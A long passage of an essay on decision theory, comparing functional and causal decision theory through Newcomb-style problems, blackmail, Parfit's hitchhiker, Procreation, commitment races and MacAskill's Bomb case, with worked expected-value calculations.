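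The commenter's point is easy to put into figures. Suppose exposure would cost the victim $100,000. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer threatens someone who would refuse, and b the probability that she threatens someone who would pay. For a demand of D dollars:

Expected loss of a refuser = 100,000e

Expected loss of a payer = D × b

If she demands $99,000, it is better to be a refuser unless she threatens refusers at least 99% as often as payers. If she demands $1, it is better to be a refuser only if she threatens payers more than 100,000 times as often as refusers. Schwarz accepted that FDT might recommend paying the dollar, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but pointed out that it would still recommend refusing a sufficiently reliable one. The calculations above support this. For a builder, the example shows that the expected loss from an agent being misread can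 be estimated in advance, and is sometimes too large to justify building a refuser.

### The costs that remain

The builder pays for the installation whether or not a predictor ever comes, so the sceptic is right that the loss is certain, though it may be small. If there is a 1% chance that the agent will face one Newcomb problem, and the predictor has not yet made its forecast, a disposition to one-box is worth $7,990 before costs, as calculated earlier. If installing the disposition costs $5,000 and proving to the predictor that it is there costs another $5,000, the builder expects to lose $2,010. At those costs, the builder should go ahead only if the chance of meeting the problem is above 1.25%.

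Proof can be the larger part of the bill, though a predictor who reads minds or code for itself saves the agent that expense.

The agent also gives up $1,000 for nothing whenever the forecast did not depend on her disposition. Let s be the share of Newcomb problems whose forecasts the installation cannot affect. If she takes one box in all of them, CDT values her disposition, per problem, at:

799,000(1 − s) − 1,000s = 799,000 − 800,000s

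| Share of forecasts the installation cannot affect | Value per problem | Value at a 1% chance of one problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | $799,000 | $7,990 |
| 50% | $399,000 | $3,990 |
| 90% | $79,000 | $790 |
| 99% | $7,000 | $70 |
| 99.875% | $0 | $0 |
| All | −$1,000 | −$10 |

Unconditional one-boxing therefore pays, even on the causal reckoning, as long as s is below 99.875%. In 800 problems, one forecast that responds to the disposition makes up for the $1,000 lost in each of the other 799. The threshold is this high because the prizes differ so much in size. If the transparent box held $500,000, the agent would gain $300,000 when the forecast responded and lose $500,000 when it didn't, so s would have to be below 37.5%.

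A defender of TDT will say that the formula overstates the loss. It treats every forecast made before the installation as beyond the agent's influence, but a predictor working from her old code may have foreseen the rewrite and filled the opaque box. Leaving the thousand dollars behind is a waste only when the forecast has no connection with her reasoning, as when the predictor tests for a gene. A TDT agent would waste the money only if she mistook such a test for a model of her mind.

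A fixed disposition can also stop being worth having when circumstances change. Suppose a builder makes an agent take only the opaque box, whatever the sums, and the transparent box later turns out to hold $900,000. With the same predictor, the agent still expects $900,000 from the opaque box. An agent known to take both would expect $1,000,000, made up of $100,000 from the opaque box and $900,000 from the transparent one. The binding therefore reduces the agent's expected winnings by $100,000. At this level of accuracy, it leaves the agent worse off whenever the transparent box holds more than $800,000.

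The remedy is to install a rule that bases the choice on the sums at stake instead of one that specifies a box. Much of the objection's appeal comes from picturing the agent as a machine that can perform only one act. This describes an agent who has thrown away the key to the transparent box, but not one who works out the best output for the problem she faces.

### Agents that need no installing

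Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents need no binding precommitments, because they can adopt the best predisposition "on the fly". An agent that was timeless from the start never has to rewrite itself. Its builder has to give it some decision procedure anyway, and once someone has worked out FDT, there is no obvious reason why it should be harder to write down than CDT.

The agent is also no worse off for its theory if it never meets a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that FDT, CDT and EDT all lead to the same choice when an agent's act is correlated only with the events it causes. This is a better answer to the worry that the predictor may never come than any estimate of how likely predictors are.

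But it doesn't remove every difficulty of construction. An FDT agent has to find out what depends on its output, which takes time and computing power, and nobody has a general method for doing it. The predictor must also be able to recognise the agent as FDT. If it can't tell an FDT agent from a CDT agent and assumes the agent will take both boxes, the FDT agent takes only the opaque box, finds it empty, and leaves the thousand behind. An agent that already runs CDT also still faces the burden of a rewrite.

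A builder can also make the disposition conditional, so that the agent takes one box only when the forecast responds to how she would choose. If the condition exempts every forecast that the installation could not cause, the agent becomes the causal successor and suffers the same losses. If it exempts only forecasts unconnected to her reasoning, and she can tell which those are, she keeps the thousand and loses nothing.

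Some losses remain under any such condition. Schwarz invented a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, which is like Newcomb's problem except that the demon fills the opaque box for people who would take both boxes in the original problem and leaves it empty for people who would take one. A reader suggested that an FDT agent would bind herself to take one box in the original problem and two in the revenge. Schwarz replied that everybody takes both boxes in the revenge anyway. If the demon has predicted correctly, those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000.

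If the demons' predictions are 90% accurate, a disposition to one-box in Newcomb's problem earns $799,000 in the original but costs $800,000 in the revenge. An agent who expected to meet each problem once would therefore lose $1,000 by having this disposition. Schwarz sees no reason to think either demon is more likely than the other, and so no general reason to want to be a one-boxer.

One commenter thought the frequencies were plainly unequal. People constantly trust others based on their perceived character, which has the structure of Newcomb's problem, but almost nobody pays people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people care about integrity and each other as well as money, so many situations that would be Newcomb problems for a selfish agent may not be problems for them. His answer weakens the practical need for a new decision theory, but it doesn't refute the commenter's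 comparison, since selfish agents still seem to be rewarded much more often for being trustworthy than for being untrustworthy.

It is also disputed whether the revenge is a fair test. Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for FDT only where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand, and this demon looks at her behaviour in a different dilemma. Schwarz doesn't see why that should be any less fair. Someone building an agent can ignore the dispute, because the agent loses the same amount of money whether or not the test is fair.

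An agent who knows about the revenge demon can take it into account, which helps the builder more. When an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem supposes that her function returns "both", everything that depends on that output changes, including the demon's forecast. If she thinks she is equally likely to face each problem, she finds that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is better by $1,000 for every pair of problems, so she takes both. The revenge therefore penalises a fixed one-boxing disposition and an FDT agent who hasn't heard of the demon, but it does not show that an informed FDT agent would take one box and be penalised.

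### Judging the whole life

The sceptic judges the agent at the moment it leaves the thousand. A builder can answer that an agent's design should be judged by how its whole life goes, including the problems it never faces because of what it is. Schwarz grants that it makes sense to count such effects, as long as they result from the agent's own dispositions. The question is then which decision rule an engineer should choose to maximise the agent's lifetime utility. By that standard, leaving the thousand is a small loss accepted for a larger gain overall.

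However, he doesn't think this guarantees that FDT will win. Someone might punish agents simply for using FDT. That would be an unfair test of the theory, but a wise engineer in that situation would still not build an FDT agent.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, programmed this kind of comparison, with FDT competing directly against other theories. This measures success over many encounters, as the engineer wants, but the result depends on which encounters the programmer includes. A world full of revenge demons would favour different agents from a world full of people deciding whom to trust.

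Schwarz also proposes a rival design, in which the engineer keeps CDT and changes what the agent wants. In his example, Twinky has been arrested with her clone. If both confess, each gets five years. If both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. CDT tells a selfish Twinky to confess. But if she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she counts two years when both stay silent and ten in every other case. Silence is then never worse for her, and it is better if the clone is silent too. Similarly, a Donald with enough pride would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than pay. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others.

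*Defending Functional Decision Theory* compares changing the agent's preferences to improving a chess program by declaring the opening position a win. The change doesn't solve the selfish prisoner's problem, and different cases need different changes, since concern for others wouldn't make Donald refuse blackmail. This is a good objection if one wants to know what a selfish agent should do. An engineer who only wants agents that cooperate and resist blackmail may not mind giving them a separate preference for each problem, and people seem to be built that way.

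Changing the preferences has its own drawbacks. If the caring prisoner also cares about a selfish stranger who is certain to confess, she is indifferent between silence and confession, because the two sentences total ten years either way. But if she stays silent, she serves all ten years herself instead of five. An FDT agent who knew that the stranger's choice was unrelated to her own would confess. When a blackmailer misjudges a proud man's pride, the man does no better than an FDT agent, because both ruin themselves. An engineer who measures success in years and dollars has moved the penalty from the decision rule to the preferences. The main advantage is that CDT approves of what the agent does, given its new preferences.

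Schwarz concedes that, in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT. But he denies that this makes FDT's advice rational in the cases where he finds it insane.

### When existence depends on the disposition

In the cases so far, an agent with the costly disposition can at least hope to end up richer. Schwarz's hardest example, Procreation, offers no such compensation. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He greatly values existing, even if his life is miserable.

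If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance that an FDT agent's father would not have had any and the agent would not exist. The agent reasons that it is better for FDT to recommend having children, so he has a child and is miserable. A CDT agent in his position reasons that his father's decision is long past, so he has no child and lives well.

*Defending Functional Decision Theory* puts figures on this. It values a life without children at $1,000,000, a miserable life with them at $100,000, and never existing at nothing. It gives the FDT agent a 99% chance of existing if his function returns "have a child", and a 1% chance if it returns "don't":

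F(child) = 0.99 × 100,000 = 99,000

F(no child) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The CDT agent takes his existence as given, compares $100,000 with $1,000,000, and stays childless. (The post says he ends up $990,000 ahead, but by its own figures the difference is $901,000.)

The FDT agent reaches his answer by not treating his own existence as settled, much as he does not treat a visible million as settled in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Many people who can accept this about a box will find it harder to accept about themselves, because they already exist while they are deciding and no choice they make will cause them to vanish.

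Some of Schwarz's readers argued that the story contradicts itself. If each generation had a child only to secure its own existence, the first ancestor would have had no reason to start, because that ancestor's existence didn't depend on anyone's similar choice. Another commenter said that the father's existence doesn't depend on his own choice in the way the son's does, so the two aren't facing the same problem. Schwarz answered that he had said only that the son has *reason to believe* his father faced the same choice. The son may be wrong, and he needn't know where the line began.

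That rescues the story from contradiction, but it makes the strength of the son's belief important. Let k be the probability that his father's choice was an output of the same function as his own, and suppose that otherwise the father would have had a child anyway. With the same values for the two lives:

F(child) = 100,000

F(no child) = 1,000,000(1 − k)

FDT recommends having the child only if k is above 90%. At k = 50%, staying childless is worth $500,000, and FDT agrees with CDT. Schwarz gives no figures. If the son valued a miserable existence at $900,000, any k above 10% would be enough. So the example works only if the son is very confident or doesn't consider misery much worse than happiness. Arguments about first ancestors and dissimilar fathers are relevant because they are reasons for the son to lower k.

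*Defending Functional Decision Theory*, by contrast, admits that FDT agents have worse lives than CDT agents in Procreation but blames the problem for giving the two agents different odds. An FDT agent whose father followed FDT is in danger of never existing, while a CDT agent with the same father is not. If the father had followed CDT instead, an FDT agent would know that his father reasoned differently and could safely stay childless, while a CDT agent, whose father reasoned as he does, would almost certainly never be born.

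The post therefore proposes a fairer version, Procreation*, in which the father followed the same procedure as the child. FDT agents have children and are miserable. CDT agents decline to have children, and because their fathers did too, almost none of them exist. The post concludes that FDT beats CDT.

A commenter objected that the person deciding already exists, so the claim that FDT wins needs an argument that one should care about how many possible histories one exists in. The reply was that the same decision procedure runs in the father and, if he has a child, again in the son, and that one is choosing for both. That is how FDT describes the case, but it doesn't explain why the son should count his absence from other histories as a loss. It is also hard to find anyone who does worse than the FDT agent. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer with a thousand dollars can compare himself with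 a one-boxer who has a million. Here the FDT agent is miserable, and there is nearly always nobody to compare him with.

The defence has conceded the sceptic's description of the penalty. Every FDT agent who ends up in this situation with a high enough k suffers it for the sake of existence, which he already has. The two sides still disagree about whether existence counts as something he gets in return. If it does, the son has made an exchange that he himself considers fair, and otherwise he gains nothing by accepting the penalty.

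Judging by whole lives doesn't settle this either, because the FDT agent's whole life is worse. One would have to judge by whole families. Suppose an engineer designs the first member of a family line in which every descendant inherits the design and no one has more than one child. If the agents are designed to stay childless, there is only one life, worth $1,000,000. If they are designed to have children, each life is worth $100,000, so the total exceeds $1,000,000 from the eleventh life on, but the average is only a tenth of what the childless life would have been worth. An engineer who wants the largest total will therefore build FDT agents, but one who wants his agents to live well will not.

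### Committing too early

A Newcomb predictor follows a fixed rule that the agent knows, so binding herself as early as possible puts her at no strategic disadvantage. When the other party is also an agent that can bind itself, each has a reason to do so first, and the resulting haste becomes a disadvantage.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this happens among consequentialists, his term for agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is worth more. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, since the other can then avoid a crash only by swerving.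 If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

Whether a commitment is early depends on how much the agent has worked out about the other agent, not on clock time. Agents learn about each other as they think, and each is vulnerable to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. An agent that commits before working out what the other will do cannot be intimidated by it, but commits while knowing very little.

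In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and punish bullies. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing the gains from a deal. Years later they meet, each makes a demand it considers reasonable, and they are locked into all-out war. Neither chose badly by its own standard at the time. Both would have done better to learn more before committing, but each had its own reason not to wait.

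Kokotajlo observes that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments all at once, which bears on the reply that an agent timeless from the start has nothing to install. An ideal updateless agent could do this safely, because its policy would already cover what to do about every kind of opponent. A real agent can't work all that out beforehand. It has to decide how long to think about what other agents will do before it settles on a policy, and it faces the same pressure to stop early. If its builder settles the policy at construction, the agent starts with commitments chosen by someone who knew less than it soon will.

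The problem is also hard to reconcile with another claim Yudkowsky and Soares make for FDT, that its followers never assign information a negative value. An agent that is still deciding on its policy may prefer not to read about an opponent's threat, though reading about it would not sway an agent whose policy was already fixed.

Kokotajlo answers the objection that clever agents would foresee the disaster. He says they would weigh the benefits of further thought, but the motive to be first would still push them to commit sooner than is good for them. He also thinks that artificial agents could make devastating commitments more easily than people can, by altering their own code. He isn't certain that the problem is large. When he first heard of updatelessness some years earlier, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to that resolution.

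*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent need not hurry, because it can think for as long as it likes provided it commits before looking at the other agent's commitment. The post also suggests how to commit so that a small misjudgement does limited damage. Two agents must divide a pie, and each commits to a share without looking at the other's commitment. If their demands overlap, each agent destroys any part of the other's share that exceeds what its own demand had left over. It then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand.

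If both agents demand 51%, the scheme leaves each with 47%. In general, if both demand x%, with x above 50, each gets (200 − 3x)%. Demands of 55% leave each with 35%, demands of 60% leave 20%, and demands of two thirds leave nothing. The scheme prevents a war over one percentage point, but Kokotajlo's two agents would need roughly the same idea of fairness for it to help them much.

Within days, the post's author reported a flaw that might be fatal. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give way to any opponent who became immovable before learning of the exception. This would spare the agent some ruinous fights, and it couldn't tempt anyone to become immovable, because anyone who knew of the exception would no longer qualify for it. But if agents adopt the exception, becoming immovable in ignorance of it is a winning move after all, and the race may start again.

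A commenter had suggested a different defence, refusing unfair offers often enough to make them unprofitable for whoever makes them. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide and lose all of it if they disagree. If one demands $6, the other can accept with a probability just under five in six, and the demander then earns slightly less on average than the $5 from an even split. This deters a demander who foresees the refusals. Against one who committed without foreseeing them, the agent who refuses gives up $4 each time and gains nothing unless the refusals somehow influence what such demanders commit to.

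## Whether it is rational to act on the disposition when it costs

Suppose the disposition was worth acquiring. The agent acquired it in time, the driver or the predictor predicted her choice correctly, and she now has the benefit she wanted. To act on the disposition, the traveller who is now safe in town must hand over the money, and the agent who can see the million must leave the thousand dollars beside it. Doing so gains her nothing now, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational.

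### Four things to assess

People apply the word "rational" to at least four things. An act is what the agent does now. A disposition is how she would choose in one kind of situation, and a policy is how she would choose given each thing she might observe. A design is the whole agent as an engineer might build it, including its decision rule and preferences.

These can get different marks in the same problem. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing both full and is right 99% of the time, the four assessments are:

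| What one assesses | What one compares it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The act of leaving the thousand, with both boxes full | Taking both boxes now | $1,000 worse |
| The disposition to leave it when both are full | The disposition to take it | $979,010 better in expectation |
| The policy of leaving it whatever she sees | Leaving it only when both are full | $10 worse in expectation |
| The design of an agent that leaves it | Other designs | Depends on which problems the agent will meet |

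MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, uses chess to explain the difference between judging acts and judging procedures. A player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. The rules are a good procedure for winning, but the winner is still whoever gives checkmate.

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several standards when they praise FDT for the utility it achieves. Sometimes they mean the utility an agent gets over her life, sometimes her average if she faced one dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes how she does in possible worlds other than her own. If they want the best procedure to run, he says, then FDT isn't competing with CDT, which is a standard for judging acts. He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure, because that depends on what the world is like and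 how much computing the agent can do.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of every theory would be pleased to hear that their daughter had adopted FDT. They say it would be strange if the correct theory were one that parents had to hide from their children. MacAskill answers that his hopes for his daughter would depend on the facts, and that he would want her to follow any other theory if people burned FDT's followers at the stake.

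Some of this dispute is about the word "rational". Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to apply it to procedures that the best theory endorses, while a defender of CDT applies it to acts, and the two can still agree on every line of the table. But an agent looking at two full boxes still has to decide whether to take the thousand, even if she knows that her disposition was an excellent one to have.

### Gauthier's principle

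David Gauthier thought that the merits of the disposition do settle what she should do. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together, but the neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once his own crops are in, helping would only make him worse off. The neighbour can see this, so they each harvest alone.

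The farmer is a poor deceiver, so he needs to give a sincere assurance. Like Kavka on the toxin, Gauthier thinks nobody can sincerely intend to do what he expects to have sufficient reason not to do. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his own reasons. The farmer aims to make his life go as well as possible. On Gauthier's account, a way of deliberating is rational if it best serves that aim, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving the assurance. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it. So the farmer should help with the second harvest, even though his life from then on would go better if he didn't.

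An earlier form of the principle, which *Preference's Progress* (1991) presents alongside the standard theory, says that a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. Both forms rest on a test for theories of rationality. According to MacIntosh in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier takes the correct theory to be the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if people obeyed it.

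One might object that the farmer should simply make himself irrational in a useful way, just as people can profit from beliefs that are still false. Gauthier rejects the comparison because beliefs are judged by whether they are true, however they were formed, and he sees no such independent standard for single acts. A causal decision theorist will say that an act's expected effects provide one. Much of the disagreement is about whether single acts have such a standard, and the harvest example doesn't settle it because both sides agree about who ends up with more corn.

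Gauthier also limits his principle. He thinks a person should honour an assurance only if he will still be better off than if he had given none. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier thinks he should break the promise, because keeping it would not leave him better off than if he had never made it. Now suppose a buyer offers $100 for something he values at more than that, and then learns that the seller would have accepted $50. He should still pay the $100, because he still gains from the purchase and because nobody would deal with a person who backed out of every offer he came to think excessive.

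### Parfit's robber

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) agrees with Gauthier about which dispositions it is rational to acquire, but denies that this makes it rational to act on them. He argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally.

Parfit's main example comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. Threats no longer work on him, and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

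Taking the drug was rational, and Gauthier replied that the man's crazy acts were rational too, since they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit then adds that the robber saw the man swallow the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. But the burning results from the best disposition the man could have had, so it is still rational under Gauthier's principle. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and notes that even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims. The case does seem to refute the principle in its general form.

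This example doesn't count against FDT. The robber gives up because he saw the man take the drug, and his decision doesn't depend on what the man burns afterwards. If the man could still deliberate by FDT, he would suppose that his decision function returned "keep the manuscripts", find that the robber would be just as helpless, and keep them. Under FDT, an act is justified only if something valuable depends on the same output, whatever disposition the act came from.

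Parfit's second case, Your Fatal Threat, is harder to answer. Two men live on a desert island, and each can read the other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The second man protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later said that one should act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better, which is close to his limit on foolish assurances. Parfit responds with a version of the story in which ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and a rescue party has just landed, so that handing over the coconut would soon leave him free. Because his disposition has still done him more good than harm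 overall, the revised principle still implies that he should refuse to hand over the coconut and die.

A third version of Gauthier's principle would cover only dispositions that it is in the agent's interest to have at the time of acting. Under this version, the man can rationally hand over the coconut, but the farmer can also rationally cheat his neighbour, because once his crops are in, he would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break his word. Gauthier needs a principle on which it is rational to keep the promise but not to ignore the threat, and Parfit argues that none of the three versions provides one.

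Parfit also objects to inferring that a theory is true because accepting it would be beneficial. Gauthier had once argued that the ordinary self-interest theory recommends replacing it with his own view. Shelly Kagan pointed out that if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's conflicting view is false. If the self-interest theory is false, its recommendation gives no support to his view. The same objection blocks any argument that FDT must be right because CDT would recommend adopting it. CDT still faces the separate complaint that a good theory ought to recommend itself.

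### Paying the driver

In the version of the hitchhiker problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the fare is $1,000, dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Before the driver looks at the traveller, her expected losses are:

Would pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

Would refuse: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Once she is in town, refusing to pay would save her $1,000. Under FDT, she should pay. Gauthier agrees, and his limit doesn't exempt her, because she is far better off after paying than if she had given the driver no assurance. On Parfit's view, a purely self-interested traveller has no reason to pay, though she was lucky to be disposed to do so.

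Many people feel sure that she should pay, but this is weak evidence for either FDT or Gauthier. The driver saved her life and she gave her word. If breaking it would trouble her more than losing $1,000, she should pay under CDT too. To test the theories, one has to imagine a traveller who feels neither gratitude nor guilt, and it is less obvious that this traveller should pay.

### Two full boxes

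Without the promise and the rescue, the hitchhiker problem becomes Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two precisely equivalent, and the payoffs match if $1,001,000 is added to each of the traveller's outcomes. Being rescued and paying is then worth $1,000,000, the same as leaving the thousand; being rescued and refusing is worth $1,001,000, the same as taking both full boxes; and being left in the desert is worth $1,000, the same as finding the second box empty. The disposition to give up $1,000 is worth $979,010 in both problems.

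Some philosophers would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since people focus on the money in one problem and on death in the desert and a moral debt in the other. They distrust intuitions that change so easily, and they conclude that one should leave the thousand dollars. But the equivalence of the two problems doesn't show which judgment to give up. Someone who is surer about taking both boxes could equally conclude that a selfish traveller should keep her money.

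A count of agents shows what the two sides are comparing. Suppose 100 agents of each kind meet the 99% predictor:

| | Find both boxes full | Find the second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents who would leave the thousand | 99 get $1,000,000 each | 1 gets $1,000 |
| 100 agents who would take it | 1 gets $1,001,000 | 99 get $1,000 each |

Defenders of FDT compare the rows, where the first group is much richer. Their critics compare agents within the first column, because an agent who sees two full boxes already knows that she is in it. Everyone in that column could have taken $1,001,000, and 99 of them turned down the extra $1,000.

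Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT. Most English speakers would say that if this agent took both boxes, she would get $1,001,000. FDT instead evaluates taking both boxes by what they would have contained if FDT recommended taking both. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are free to evaluate acts this way but should stop presenting the result as what would happen if she acted differently. He notes that in some problems FDT evaluates an act only by scenarios in which the agent never performs it. For example, FDT rates refusing a blackmailer highly because no threat would arrive if FDT recommended refusing.

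### The bomb

MacAskill's example, Bomb, relies on this feature of FDT. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left holds a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left only if it predicted she would take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent learns from a note that it predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, is happy, and will never face another predictor.

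Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take Left, because if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and there would be no bomb. He thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his minimal requirement that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will yield should choose the act that yields most. Choosing this way requires no theory of expected utility. He adds that a similar principle for near certainty will do if one doubts that anybody is ever entirely certain.

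The disposition FDT recommends is nevertheless a good one to have beforehand. Let e be the predictor's error rate, and let D be the number of dollars that burning to death is as bad as losing. Call an agent a Left-taker or a Right-taker according to what she would do on seeing the bomb:

Expected loss of a Left-taker = D × e

Expected loss of a Right-taker = 100 × (1 − e)

With an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, being a Left-taker is better unless D is more than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If D is $10 million, being a Left-taker is better as long as the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions. A CDT agent with these values would bind herself to take Left if she had the chance before the forecast.

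*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) relies on this calculation. In all but one of a trillion trillion situations, the predictor foresees that the Left-taker will take Left, so she keeps both her life and her $100. The post quotes a commenter who compares MacAskill's argument to pointing at the people whose plane crashed. Similarly, if a $100 lottery ticket has a one in a trillion trillion chance of winning a million dollars, describing the winning draw doesn't show that buying the ticket is wise.

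These comparisons leave out what the agent knows. Passengers board without knowing which plane will crash, and the ticket buyer doesn't know the result of the draw, but the agent in Bomb is certain which case she is in. Someone who is certain that a plane will crash should not board it, however safe flying is in general.

FDT's defenders do better to say that her decision function ran in the simulation as well as in her, and that she is choosing its output for both. The function can't then return "Left" in the simulation and "Right" when the bomb is real. This explains why an agent who makes an exception for emergencies loses money. If she follows FDT except when it would burn her to death, the predictor foresees the exception and puts the bomb in Left, so she loses $100 almost every time. But it doesn't explain why she should burn now. Nobody in her world gains anything from it, and the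 $100 is saved only in possibilities that she knows did not come about, just as the prize in counterfactual mugging is won only in such possibilities.

In the two easier cases, the traveller and the agent with two full boxes have already benefited from their disposition, but the agent in Bomb has received nothing from hers. Gauthier's limit, extended from assurances to dispositions, therefore gives the answers that many people want in all three cases. The first two agents should act on their disposition, because even then they are better off than if they had lacked it. The agent in Bomb should take Right, because without the disposition she would have been alive and $100 poorer. The drawback is that others can foresee when she will back out, and in Bomb this costs her $100.

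### What the simulation sees

In a comment on the critique, Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, defends choosing Left by asking where the problem's probabilities come from. The description of Bomb includes an error rate, so it covers outcomes other than the one the agent faces. Demski thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across the whole setup. This updateless standard favours a policy that includes taking Left in Bomb.

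MacAskill objects that this standard gives the wrong answer when someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones tastes both and prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by her earlier probabilities, but she should obviously have hummus. Demski replies that the standard ranks policies, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "always choose avocado" even by the earlier probabilities. He is right about the sandwiches, where his standard and ordinary updating agree, as they did for the balls in Dai's urn. They disagree in Bomb, and someone who already accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will take that as a reason to reject his standard.

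Another comment points out that MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it didn't, the predictor learned only what the agent does when there is no bomb. An FDT agent could then take Left when it sees no bomb and Right when it sees one, and be no worse off for it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, from July 2026, removes this ambiguity by restating the problem so that the predictor forecasts what the agent will do on seeing a bomb in Left, and the error rate applies to that situation.

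If the predictor still works by simulation after this repair, the agent can't tell by looking whether she is the simulated one. Suppose she follows CDT and cares what happens to the real agent. With two full boxes, she should leave the thousand if there is more than about one chance in a thousand that she is the simulation, since her choice would then cause the predictor to fill the box. With the bomb, if D is $10 million, she should take Left only if the chance that she is real is below about one in 100,000. A convinced Left-taker could claim such odds, because her simulation always sees a bomb while the real Left-taker almost never does. MacAskill can rule this out by stipulating that she is certain what her act will bring about, as he does when he applies Guaranteed Payoffs. This preserves the objection but takes the case even further from anything an agent could learn by looking into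 a box.

### Good dispositions and bad acts

A causal decision theorist can praise the disposition and still condemn acting on it. Schwarz takes this view of his $1 blackmail case. It is good to be someone whom blackmailers leave alone, but the victim already faces a threat and can no longer choose to avoid being threatened. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

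MacAskill turns the idea into a general theory, which he calls global CDT. Under this theory, the right thing of any kind, whether an act, a disposition or a set of rules, is the one that maximises expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act is to defect, but if other people can tell what sort of person one is, it is right to be someone who cooperates. He sees no paradox in this, because the disposition is rational and only the act it leads to is irrational.

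*Desirable dispositions and rational actions*, a post on Less Wrong, defends the same distinction but quotes a reply that only dispositions matter. According to the reply, an agent could take both boxes only by running some instruction in her source code, and the predictor would have read that instruction and left the second box empty. This gives a programmer good reason to think only about dispositions, since a programmer chooses nothing else, but it doesn't show that acts can't be judged rational or irrational. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one in a hundred agents who take both boxes will still find the second box full and leave with $1,001,000.

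Parfit accepts an awkward consequence of the split verdict, which is that an agent can't always do what the self-interest theory calls rational. If she acquires the best disposition, some of her later acts will be irrational, and if she doesn't, she acted irrationally in failing to acquire it. She may also find it hard to acquire a disposition to do what she thinks irrational. Parfit suggests that she might need drugs, hypnosis or a false belief about what is rational. On this view, an agent could do best by sincerely believing a theory like Gauthier's, even though it is false.

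### Which earlier standpoint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, also reaches a middle position. He is most convinced by a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of a deterministic program, each of which can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Whatever one copy does, the other does too, so he thinks each should send the million. This argument doesn't rely on earlier commitments, and he thinks it works as well after the copying as before.

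In other cases, he suspects, one should go further and follow the policy one would have wanted to commit to from a standpoint that sets aside some of what one now knows. He is sympathetic to this. The agent will sometimes choose a smaller payoff even when she is certain of both payoffs, but he doesn't think this is a decisive objection, and he thinks some of the argument about such cases is about words. He is much less sure which standpoint to use, or what policy one would choose from it.

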